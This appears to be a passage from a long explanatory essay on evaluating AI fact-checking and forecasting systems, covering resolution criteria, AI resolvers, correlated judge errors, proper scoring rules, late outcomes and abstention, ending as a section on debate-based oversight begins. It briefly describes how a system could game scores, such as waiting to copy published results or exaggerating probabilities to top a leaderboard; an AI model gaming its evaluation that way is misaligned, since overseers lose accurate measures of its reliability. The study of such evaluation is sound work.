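The draft separates the date of the event from the deadline for evidence, which the Strategy contract failed to do. If the ministry reveals on 12 April that it closed the fund on the 8th and has no plans to reopen it, the answer is "yes". The answer is still "yes" if the ministry reopens the fund in June, because the claim was about April. The answer is clearly "no" if the page shows that applications are open or gives the date of the next round.

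Testing a draft on awkward cases shows where it differs from the original claim. If the ministry closed the fund for a month to investigate a fraud and had not yet set a reopening date, the answer under the draft is "yes", although few people would call that abandonment. If ministers decided in private on 3 April to end the fund but left the application page up until May, the answer is "no", although the politician was right about what mattered.

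The evaluator could add a second item, "Had ministers decided by 10 April to end the fund?" This is closer to what most people mean by "abandoned", but, as with the question about the minister's threat, it is unclear how to establish that the answer is "no". A third item, "Had the government announced by 10 April that the fund would end?", is easy to settle either way but less informative.

Judging each part of a claim separately is better than forcing the parts into one verdict. "Closed to applications, yes; cancellation announced, no; private decision, unknown" gives a reader more information than "half true", and an evaluator can check each part of an AI system's answer against it. Separate verdicts also take more work. Metaculus rejects most questions that would need more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's time, but a fact-checker who applied the same limit would have to reject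 most claims.

### Where news claims differ

Forecasters read the criteria before they take part, so it is fair to hold them to the exact wording. The politician and the people who shared the post never agreed that "abandoned" meant "closed to new applications". A strict reading can be unfair to a speaker, who may be marked wrong under a definition that somebody else wrote afterwards.

It can be unfair to the AI system for the same reason. If the evaluator asks only whether the government has abandoned the scheme and marks the answer against the table, the system may lose credit for choosing another sensible meaning. Showing it the table solves that problem but makes the test easier, since working out what a vague claim could mean is much of a fact-checker's job. It is fairer to ask the original question, let the system state how it reads "abandoned", and judge the verdict under that reading,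 with a separate mark for whether the reading was reasonable. Checkers will sometimes disagree about the separate mark.

Platforms can also reject vague questions. News organisations cannot be as selective, because the claims that spread fastest on the morning of a fire may be ones that no official source will address for months. Although Polymarket can choose its questions, it still ended up in arguments over what "permanent" and "live" meant.

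Leaving hard questions unscored is the platforms' habit least worth copying. It is reasonable for forecasts, since nobody can say whether 70% was a good forecast if the outcome never became clear. Applied to Verrow, it would remove the claim that the watchman was asleep, because it is ambiguous, and the claim that the town ignored warnings, because it is badly worded. An overconfident AI system would mislead readers most on these claims, because no later report will correct it. Evaluators can also score both claims in part. The watchman claim keeps its evidence-bound label of "unverified", so an evaluator can still fail a system that answered "true". For the warnings claim, the evaluator can check whether the system reported the late repair and the refusal, and whether it told the reader that the rest depends on what "ignored" means.

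## Letting AI systems settle the questions

Careful resolution by people is slow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert forecaster settled 100 questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking the 1,555,275 requests for verdicts that Renault and colleagues counted on X in eight months would take about 337,000 hours, or a year's work for about 170 people. An AI resolver is far cheaper. The one built by UMA, whose token holders vote on Polymarket's disputes, costs about half a cent per question, according to Kota.

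An AI resolver may make the same mistakes as the AI system it is marking, in which case the evaluation counts those mistakes as correct answers.

### How often AI resolvers are right

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch automated the whole process. In autumn 2025 their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other agents kept only those they rated good, unambiguous and "very certainly" resolvable by an AI agent. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,499 questions due to resolve by the end of December.

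In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. If the three did not all agree, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 served as tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions "yes" and 1,058 "no", and annulled five.

The human expert's 100 questions were a random sample of these, and the system made four errors on them. It gave two wrong answers, one in each direction, and answered two questions that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because they began by treating every error rate as equally likely, which in effect adds one error and one correct answer to the sample.

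Three of the 100 questions needed annulling, which suggests an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus in the past. Bosse and colleagues count this in favour of their questions, but the interval around their estimate, from 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. Their filters had also removed questions that an AI agent might struggle to settle. Breaking news doesn't go through such filters, so an error rate of 5% is probably optimistic for news claims.

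The Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, which was given only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to accept snippets from Google's results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source. The prompt may have contributed, since it begins with a request for a yes-or-no answer.

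One question was whether the US transport department would list any new road-safety grants on its awards page between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini looked at the January version of the page, saw a "last updated" date within the period and gave an answer. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify what the page had shown or found archived copies from the right dates. A resolver that rarely annuls questions would also answer the one about the sleeping watchman in Verrow, and an evaluator would then grade other systems against that answer.

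Kota tested simpler resolvers on 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. The resolvers were DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and a small OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results. All three read the same set of up to ten web documents and had to answer yes or no. Each model was right on 81% to 82% of the questions. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right on 83.4%, only 12 questions more than the best single model. The weighted vote was right on 93% of questions about sports, 79% about politics and 58% about companies.

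Kota sorts the failures into five kinds and gives examples of four:

- **Missing evidence:** none of the ten documents mentioned that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*.
- **Confusion about time:** the documents held only old forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, and the models concluded that it had not passed 6,699.99.
- **Invention:** asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, one model took "Star" to be a performer.
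- **Shared bias:** the documents implied that a US budget bill would cut Medicaid by more than $800 billion, but the models would not answer "yes" without proof that it had become law.

In all four examples, every model answered "no" when the right answer was "yes". The format had no "unverified" option, so missing proof led to a "no", as in Polymarket's dispute over Strategy's bitcoin. Kota proposes letting the models abstain.

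The fifth kind of failure is persuasion. In a separate debate run, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers, and accuracy was only 76.1%. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, for a net loss of two correct ones, so the figures do not support Kota's conclusion that confident but mistaken models talked others out of correct answers. Even before the debate, unanimous answers in this run were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the run without debate, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

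### Why agreement is weak evidence

Bosse and colleagues consulted the tiebreaker only when the Gemini agents disagreed, so they treated agreement as a sign that an answer was right. But the two agents with the same prompt disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on 100 to 102. Some of the agreement between the two copies therefore came from their shared prompt, and their votes should count as less than two independent opinions. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, running more copies would add no evidence that the answer was right.

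Asking a model the same question repeatedly has the same limitation. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets, three times each. The models matched the final outcome on 71% to 90% of the markets. Qwen Max, from Alibaba, gave the same answer all three times on 249 markets but matched the outcome on only 231. It therefore contradicted the official result all three times on at least 18 markets, though some of those official results may have been wrong.

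Statisticians can estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, then:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of the 51 may be matters of opinion, since the reference label was the majority answer of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people were divided.

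Kota's results show what this means for a resolver:

| Votes of the three models | Questions | Majority right | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

A split vote is a good warning, but 114 of the 203 wrong answers were unanimous. An evaluator could identify most of those from the models' confidence. Accepting only the answers in the first row would mean sending 53% of the questions to people.

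### When checking against a source helps

Unanimous errors are most likely when AI judges rely on memory. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true claims from FEVER, a Wikipedia-based dataset, and changed a number or a name in each. They asked three small models whether the claims were correct. Without a source, all three models accepted the same 58 of the 300 claims with a changed number, 2.7 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. One of these claims gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as 14 July 2013 instead of 12 July. Having a person check only the claims on which the models disagreed would have missed all 58.

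When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges the abstract of the relevant paper as a trusted reference, the number of false scientific claims the judges unanimously accepted fell from ten of 190 to none. A panel of larger models without the abstracts did worse on the false claims, unanimously accepting 21 of the 190, though it also accepted more of the true ones.

JuryProbe is a procedure for deciding when a panel of judges needs sources. It uses claims with known labels to measure how often the judges accept the same false claims. If they do this too often, the panel checks every claim it has accepted against a reference.

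The procedure depends on finding the right reference. When a simple search program chose one sentence for each scientific claim, the panel accepted 3 false claims instead of 40, but it also accepted only 56 of the 190 true ones instead of 113. The panel accepted about 1% of self-contradictory claims without references and 14% with them, perhaps because the judges compared each claim with the reference and overlooked the claim's own logic. The panel also needs retesting when the type of claim changes. A panel that had passed the test on self-contradictory claims accepted 43% of claims with changed numbers.

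All of Zhou and Lin's trusted references were correct. But on 5 March, the obvious reference for the depot claim was the fire service's statement, and judges who followed it would all have rejected a true claim.

### When the resolver shares the tested system's mistakes

An AI resolver can rely on the same early reports as the system it is marking, just as a fact-checker can. On 6 March, the resolver and the system might both have called the depot claim false based on the spokesman's statement, and the evaluation would have marked the system correct. Shared training data could also give both systems the same false belief, and a shared developer could have trained both to treat a lack of news as a "no".

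If a system is right on 90% of claims and the resolver is wrong on 5%, then by the formula for shared errors given earlier, the system scores 86% when their errors are independent and 95% when the system repeats all of the resolver's errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. An evaluator who keeps using an old model to settle questions may therefore miss some of the improvement in newer systems.

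Excluding the resolver's own developer from the test is not enough to prevent bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

Overlap can also occur in news verification because systems read the same pages. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) tracked Grok's answers about an AI-generated video of damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 34% of the answers treated the damage as real, including some that placed it at another airport. The answers improved once Grok began citing the note. An evaluator who took the reference label from that note would have been testing whether Grok could read it, and Grok's answers would have matched the label even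 if the note had been wrong.

Wack and Warren wanted to find out whether Grok was simply affirming or denying everything, so they asked Perplexity to judge a sample of the posts that Grok had checked. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This showed that Grok was not simply doing either, but not how often it was right, because the two systems may have relied on the same wrong reports.

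In the FutureSearch study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Mistakes it made in both roles probably don't explain the whole lead. Two wrong answers in the sample of 100 suggest about 30 among the 1,499 questions. For those 30 to explain the lead, Gemini would have needed to assign the wrong answer a probability about 37 percentage points higher than GPT-5 did, on average. But the sample is too small to rule out three times as many wrong answers, in which case a difference of about 12 points would be enough.

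### What the safeguards leave uncovered

The simplest safeguard is to use resolvers from different developers, but these can still err on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors coincided even across two different kinds of AI judge.

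Wrong labels may explain part of that correlation, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to be wrong. Suppose three judges are each right 97% of the time and make independent mistakes, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge would score about 92%, and the apparent errors of any two judges would have a correlation of about 0.59.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones, but more independent judges are not necessarily more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

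Fixing the sources in advance prevents a resolver from settling a claim on whatever snippet it finds first. It does not help if the source is wrong or publishes nothing. For all three questions that the FutureSearch expert annulled, the source had published nothing, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Search results cannot always replace the missing data. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list because they treated a lack of news reports as evidence that nothing had been added.

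People can also check every question on which the AI systems disagree. For the FutureSearch questions, this would have taken 131 checks, or about 28 hours at 13 minutes each, instead of 325 hours for the full set. In Kota's test, perfect human answers to every split vote would have raised accuracy from 82.9% to 90.4% but left all 114 unanimous errors uncorrected. Evaluators also cannot easily set the hard questions aside beforehand. When Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

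Only a random audit that includes unanimous answers can show how often those answers are wrong. The audit should also record whether the tested system made the same mistakes, because shared mistakes inflate its score. Auditing 100 questions takes about 22 hours, but four errors are too few to estimate reliably how often the tested system shares them. An audited sample can help correct the overall score, but mistakes outside the sample remain.

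Auditors should answer before they see the resolver's reasoning. FutureSearch prompts for a "bullet-proof argument", and Kota cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Even an auditor who works independently can make the same mistake as the resolver if both rely on the same early reports. A person checking the depot claim on 6 March would probably have confirmed the wrong answer, so evaluators need to recheck at least part of the audited sample after later evidence appears.

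## Scoring verdicts when outcomes are late, missing or disputed

Once a resolver has settled a claim, marking the verdicts on it only as right or wrong loses information. A system that gave the depot claim a 45% chance of being true and one that gave it 2% both leaned towards "false", but if the claim was true, the 2% verdict would have misled readers far more. A scoring rule captures this difference by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a number.

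### Why an honest probability scores best

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A verdict of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so the same verdict scores 0.36 if the claim is true and 1.20 if it is false. Lower is better for both.

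Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. The table shows the average penalty for different verdicts under these two rules, and under a simpler rule where the penalty is the absolute difference between the verdict's probability and the outcome.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
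| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 |

If a system believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true, it does best under the Brier and log scores by answering 70%, but under the plain gap between verdict and outcome it does best by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest probability gets the best average score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove in *Foresight Arena* that the Brier score is proper by showing that a verdict of *p* on a claim with a true chance of *q* receives an average penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and the second is due to luck and can't be avoided.

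The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they differ most at extreme probabilities. A wrong verdict given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely rises, but the log penalty reaches 6.9. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants good forecasts of rare but consequential events. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the platform accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, since a wrong claim of certainty would otherwise receive an infinite penalty. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that capping the penalty instead, by putting a floor under the probability, makes the log score no longer exactly proper. Once the penalty stops growing, a system that is almost certain gets a better expected score by claiming to be certain.

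Another drawback of the log score for news claims is its sensitivity to wrong labels. Suppose a system is always right but 5% of the labels are wrong. Its average penalty would be 0.35 if it answered with 99.9% confidence and 0.20 if it answered with 95%, so it would score better by hedging against the labellers' mistakes. Under the Brier score, the two penalties would be nearly the same, at 0.050 and 0.048.

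A proper score also stops rewarding honest probabilities if the prize depends on rank or on passing a threshold. *Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in which players just behind the leader did better to exaggerate their probabilities near the end, because only a lucky gamble could win. MacKay, who was leading the 2010 tournament with a few games to go, submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones calculated beforehand. A developer who releases whichever model tops a leaderboard creates similar incentives.

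### Calibration and luck

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often claims turn out true, so about 80% of the claims it rates 80% likely should be true. One wrong verdict is weak evidence that a system is miscalibrated. Suppose that on 5 March a system had rated the depot claim 80% likely to be false. A calibrated system is wrong on one in five such verdicts. An overconfident system whose 80% verdicts are right only 60% of the time is wrong on two in five, so it is only twice as likely to make this mistake. Eight mistakes in 20 such verdicts would be much better evidence, since a calibrated system makes at least that many only about 3% of the time.

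A common summary is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and averages the gap between the stated probability and the share of true claims, giving more weight to fuller bands. A low error doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are informative. If half of all claims are true, a system that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate true claims from false ones, and its Brier score is 0.25. A calibrated system that answers 80% for half of the claims and 20% for the rest gets a better score of 0.16. In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into the uncertainty of the claims, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how well the verdicts separate true claims from false ones.

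Luck also makes it hard to tell two systems apart. Suppose every claim in a test has a 70% chance of being true, and one system always answers 70% while the other always answers 60%. On a true claim the 70% system does better by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. On a false claim it does worse by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. Its average lead is therefore 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per claim.

The lead on a single claim varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.21, or about 0.092. Over *n* independent claims, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092/√*n*. For a lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, √*n* must be about 18.3, so *n* must be about 340. Even then, the measured lead would fall short of two standard errors half the time. Exceeding two standard errors in 80% of tests would take about 680 claims.

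Other calculations give similar numbers. MacKay estimates that over 100 even-odds questions, a forecaster who is ten points off has a 16% chance of outscoring one who knows the true probabilities, and over 400 questions a 2% chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an AI system whose forecasts typically differ from market prices by 15 points needs about 350 predictions to show a Brier lead of 0.02 over the market, and about four times as many (1,392) to show a lead of 0.01.

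Many tests are smaller than this. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating. The smallest change in log score it could reliably detect was between 0.023 and 0.061, depending on the setting. The changes it observed were smaller, between 0.008 and 0.022, so "no significant effect" in such a test is little evidence that deliberation makes no difference.

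All these figures hold only if both systems judged the same claims. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. If one system scores 0.15 on last month's claims and another scores 0.18 on this month's, the difference may be due entirely to the claims.

### Several claims about one event

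The fire in Verrow could produce ten claims about the cause, the first alarm, the number of buses lost and so on. A system that trusted the fire service's first statement might get several of them wrong for that one reason. Counting them as ten independent tests exaggerates how much the evaluator has learned.

The formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges also gives the effective number of claims in a test. Suppose a test has 340 claims, ten from each of 34 events, and the score differences within an event have a correlation of 0.5. The test is as informative as one with 340 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 62, independent claims. Matching 340 independent claims would take 1,870 claims from 187 events.

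*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) applies this reasoning to rankings of models that forecast numerical series, and counts each data source, rather than each test, as one unit of evidence. One leaderboard had 27 tests from 19 sources. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was 19 times the typical gap between neighbouring entries, and it could not distinguish any of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. For news, an evaluator can get a realistic margin of error by resampling whole events instead of single claims, as Ye and colleagues did with the 230 test events in *Forecast-Dojo*.

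### When some outcomes are late

Suppose an evaluator has collected 1,000 verdicts from an AI system. By the first report, 600 of the claims have settled, and the system was right on 540 of them, or 90%. The other 400 settle during the following year, and it was right on 260, or 65%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is therefore 80%. The evaluator marked every verdict correctly, but the early report was ten points too high because the claims that settled quickly were easier. When that report came out, the evaluator could be certain only that the final accuracy would be between 54% (if every pending verdict proved wrong) and 94% (if every one proved right).

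Weighting can narrow this range. The evaluator estimates each claim's chance of settling by the report date and weights each settled claim by one divided by that chance. Suppose half of the 1,000 claims were about things like sports results and votes, which settle at once, and half were about things like the causes of accidents, which have a 20% chance of settling in time.

| | Quick claims | Slow claims |
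|---|---|---|
| Verdicts collected | 500 | 500 |
| Settled by the first report | 500 | 100 |
| Right among those settled | 475 | 65 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 |
| Right after weighting | 475 | 325 |

The weighted estimate is (475 + 325) / 1,000, or 80%. Each settled slow claim counts for itself and four still pending. The evaluator can estimate the chance of settling from batches of similar claims that have had years to settle.

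The method assumes that, among claims of the same kind, those that settled early are no easier than those still pending. If the system had been right on 80 of the 100 early slow claims but only 65% of the later ones, the weighted estimate would be 87.5% and the true accuracy 81.5%. Weighting also makes the estimate less certain, because 100 claims now determine half of it. The 600 settled claims give about as much precision as 333 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot help with the claim about the sleeping watchman, which has no chance of settling.

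Scoring only the settled cases is badly misleading when one answer can arrive sooner than the other. Suppose a system gives each of 100 ministers a 30% chance of resigning within a year, and 30 eventually do. After three months, ten have resigned and the other 90 cases are unsettled. All ten settled cases are resignations, so the 30% forecast looks far too low even though it is perfectly calibrated. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) reports this effect in Metaculus data. Only 35 of 2,018 settled questions had a scheduled date still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann recommends scoring a question only after its scheduled date, even if the answer is known sooner.

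News claims about the past rarely have a scheduled date when the outcome will be known. An evaluator can set a scoring date, such as a year after each claim was made, but that does not help with claims that a leak could confirm and nothing could refute.

Early settlement may also change what forecasters say. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) compares 202 Metaculus users' forecasts of events with fixed dates, such as elections, with their forecasts of events that could happen at any time before a deadline. The users were well calibrated on fixed dates. On events that could come early, their average forecast was 79%, but the actual frequency was 70%. Hoga and Lehmann attribute this to impatience, since users who forecast a high probability get their points as soon as the event happens. As evidence, they note that users gave probabilities that were too low when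 a question asked whether something would *not* happen. But users who simply expect events too soon would make the same error.

A developer can distort a language model's probabilities by training it only on claims that have already settled. Suppose half of a group of similar claims are true, and by the training date half of the true claims but only a tenth of the false ones have settled. Then 83% of the settled claims are true, and the model learns to give claims of this kind an 83% probability of being true when the correct figure is 50%.

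Evaluators can cause a similar problem by choosing claims according to how they came out. If 900 rumours of some kind are false and 100 are true, a verdict of 10% on each is calibrated. In a balanced test with 100 of each, that verdict has a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Giving each false rumour a weight of nine restores the score to 0.09, its value on all 1,000 rumours. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on simulated worlds, applied similar weights because it had picked questions evenly across bands of probability. The weights hardly changed the models' average score or ranking, but they raised the measured error of always answering 50% by 28%.

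### When qualified raters disagree

No later report will settle whether Verrow "ignored" the warnings about its chargers. An evaluator can still have a panel of fact-checkers rate the claim and score a system against the spread of their ratings. If a share *q* of qualified raters call the claim true, and the evaluator uses the rating of one rater picked at random as the label, the expected Brier score of a verdict *p* is again (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

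Suppose two-thirds of raters call the claim true. The unavoidable part of the penalty is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22, and a system that answers 67% receives only that. Answering 100% gives a penalty of 0.33, and answering 50% gives 0.25. If the evaluator instead uses the majority rating as the label, the penalty is 0 for answering 100% and 0.11 for answering 67%, so the system learns to answer with certainty even when raters really disagree. Subtracting the unavoidable part from each penalty lets an evaluator compare results on disputed and undisputed claims.

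In practice nobody knows *q*, and a panel of three gives only a rough estimate. If the evaluator scores a system's answer by its squared distance from the share observed in a panel of *k* raters, even an answer of exactly *q* receives an average penalty of *q*(1 − *q*)/*k*. That is 0.074 for a panel of three and 0.007 for a panel of thirty.

A probability of 67% on the depot claim is about a fire, but on the warnings claim it is a prediction of how fact-checkers will use a word. The evaluator should therefore ask the system directly what share of fact-checkers would call the claim true, and keep those scores separate from scores on settled facts.

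### When the verdict changes

Suppose a system gave the depot claim a 40% chance of being true on 4 March, cut this to 10% on 5 March after the spokesman blamed the diesel pumps, and returned to 40% on 12 March when the fire service withdrew the statement. It stayed there until the investigator's report on 14 November and then moved to 99%. Its Brier score depends heavily on which of these verdicts the evaluator uses:

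| What the evaluator scores | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The first verdict | 0.36 |
| The last verdict, after the report | 0.0001 |
| The average over the 255 days before the report | 0.37 |
| The average over readers, if 30% asked on 4 March, 60% in the next week and 10% later | 0.63 |

Scoring only the first verdict rewards careful judgment when people want an answer, but does not reward later corrections. A system scored only on its last verdict can do well by waiting and copying the published result. Metaculus averages scores over time to reward people for updating their forecasts promptly. But when a news claim takes months to settle, a time average gives very little weight to the first week, when most readers see the claim. If the platform has readership data, it can correct this by weighting scores by how many people read the claim at each point.

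The simplest way to compare systems is to question them all at the same preset times. Metaculus calls the resulting score a "spot" score and has used it to compare AI systems with professional forecasters on shared questions (*AI forecasting in 2026*, 2026). The timing can matter more than the choice of model. In *Forecast-Dojo*, which uses an adapted Brier score from 0 to 2, Ye and colleagues found that the average for models with search tools improved from 0.670 on the earliest third of each event's forecast dates to 0.606 on the latest third. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-5.6 Sol (0.554) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.603).

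Scoring forecasts from several dates can also help in training. For *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events, once with one forecast date per event and once with several, and always scored the forecasts against the eventual outcome. Using several dates improved the score on later events from 0.668 to 0.626 (lower is better). The gain was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Some of the gain may come from variety, since the model trained on several dates saw almost four times as many different situations.

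### When the system declines to answer

A system can also decline to give a verdict. This differs from answering "unverified", which is a judgment about the evidence, so an evaluator can score it against an evidence-bound label. If the evaluator leaves declined claims out without penalty, a system can improve its score by answering only the easy ones. The system should always guess if declining counts as a wrong answer.

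A penalty for wrong answers lets the evaluator choose how confident a system should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining earns 0. A system that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average when it answers, so answering is better than declining only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. A platform that thinks one false verdict does as much harm as four correct ones do good should set the penalty at 4.

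With the Brier score, the evaluator can set a fixed penalty for declining to answer. An honest verdict of *p* receives an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), so if the penalty for declining is 0.16, answering is better when *p* is above 80% or below 20%. If the penalty for declining is 0.25, declining is never better than an honest answer, because the system could answer 50% and receive the same penalty.

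How an evaluator scores missing answers can change the result of a comparison. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues replaced each missing or unusable forecast with equal probabilities for every option. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 when it could carry notes from one date to the next, but this doesn't show that the notes improved its forecasts. Its share of unusable answers fell from 4.49% to 0.53%, and where it gave a usable answer both with and without notes, its score was 0.001 worse with them.

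### How the choice of score changes a model

In theory, every proper score teaches a model to give its honest probability. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this in practice. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was trained on 7,076 questions drawn from the news, once with each of five proper scores as the reward, and the resulting models were tested on 965 other questions. The table gives the results for three of the scores.

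| Reward used in training | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| A score that concentrates on errors near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |

The log and Brier rewards produced equally accurate models, but the log-trained one was better calibrated. This held when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each reward, with an average calibration error of 0.043 for log and 0.066 for Brier. They also estimate that the log-trained models' answers varied less at random, while the Brier-trained models made better use of relevant information. A platform that shows readers one answer might therefore prefer the log-trained model, while one that averages many answers might prefer the Brier-trained model. The evidence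 comes from a single base model, and the other three rewards had only one training run each.

The training method can also undo the effect of a proper score. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer the same question several times and pushes it towards the answers that scored above the group's average. The standard version divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, Ye and colleagues found that this division made the model's probabilities steadily worse, mainly through overconfidence. The share of questions on which its top answer was right hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

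The reason is that the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose the model's answers cluster around a correct 70%. Their Brier scores lie closer together if the event happens than if it doesn't, so dividing by the spread gives extra weight to cases where the event happens. Ye and colleagues' formula would move the model from 70% towards about 84%.

Luck affects training as well as evaluation. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, notes that a correct probability can score badly on a single outcome, as when a model gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six and it does. Levy therefore trained small models to match current Polymarket prices. This avoids the luck of single outcomes and the wait for them, but the model learns the market's mistakes too. Levy's main measure was closeness to market prices, which could not reveal those mistakes.

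### What a report of scores should state

- How the evaluator chose the claims, when, and how many separate events they cover.
- Whether the reference labels are final or evidence-bound, and which version of them the evaluator used.
- How many claims have settled, how many are pending, and how many the evaluator annulled and why.
- The score on settled claims, the weighted estimate for all claims with its assumption, and the best and worst results still possible.
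- The scoring rule, any limits on probabilities, and what a constant answer would score on the same claims.
- Calibration, with the number of verdicts in each band.
- A margin of error that treats claims about one event as related, and the smallest difference between systems that the test could detect.
- When each system gave its verdicts, and how the evaluator combined verdicts that changed.
- How often each system declined or gave an unusable answer, and what that cost it.
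- A separate score for disputed claims, with the number of raters and how they divided.

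## Overseeing verdicts before the outcome is known

Until a claim has a reference label to score against, an overseer has to use a substitute for the outcome, such as a judge's decision after hearing both sides, a comparison of the system's answers with each other or with people's answers, or a check of the sources the system cites.

### Debate before a judge

Debate between AI systems relies on the idea that a lie should be harder to defend than to expose, even when the judge knows less than the debaters. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. That answer is often assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time.

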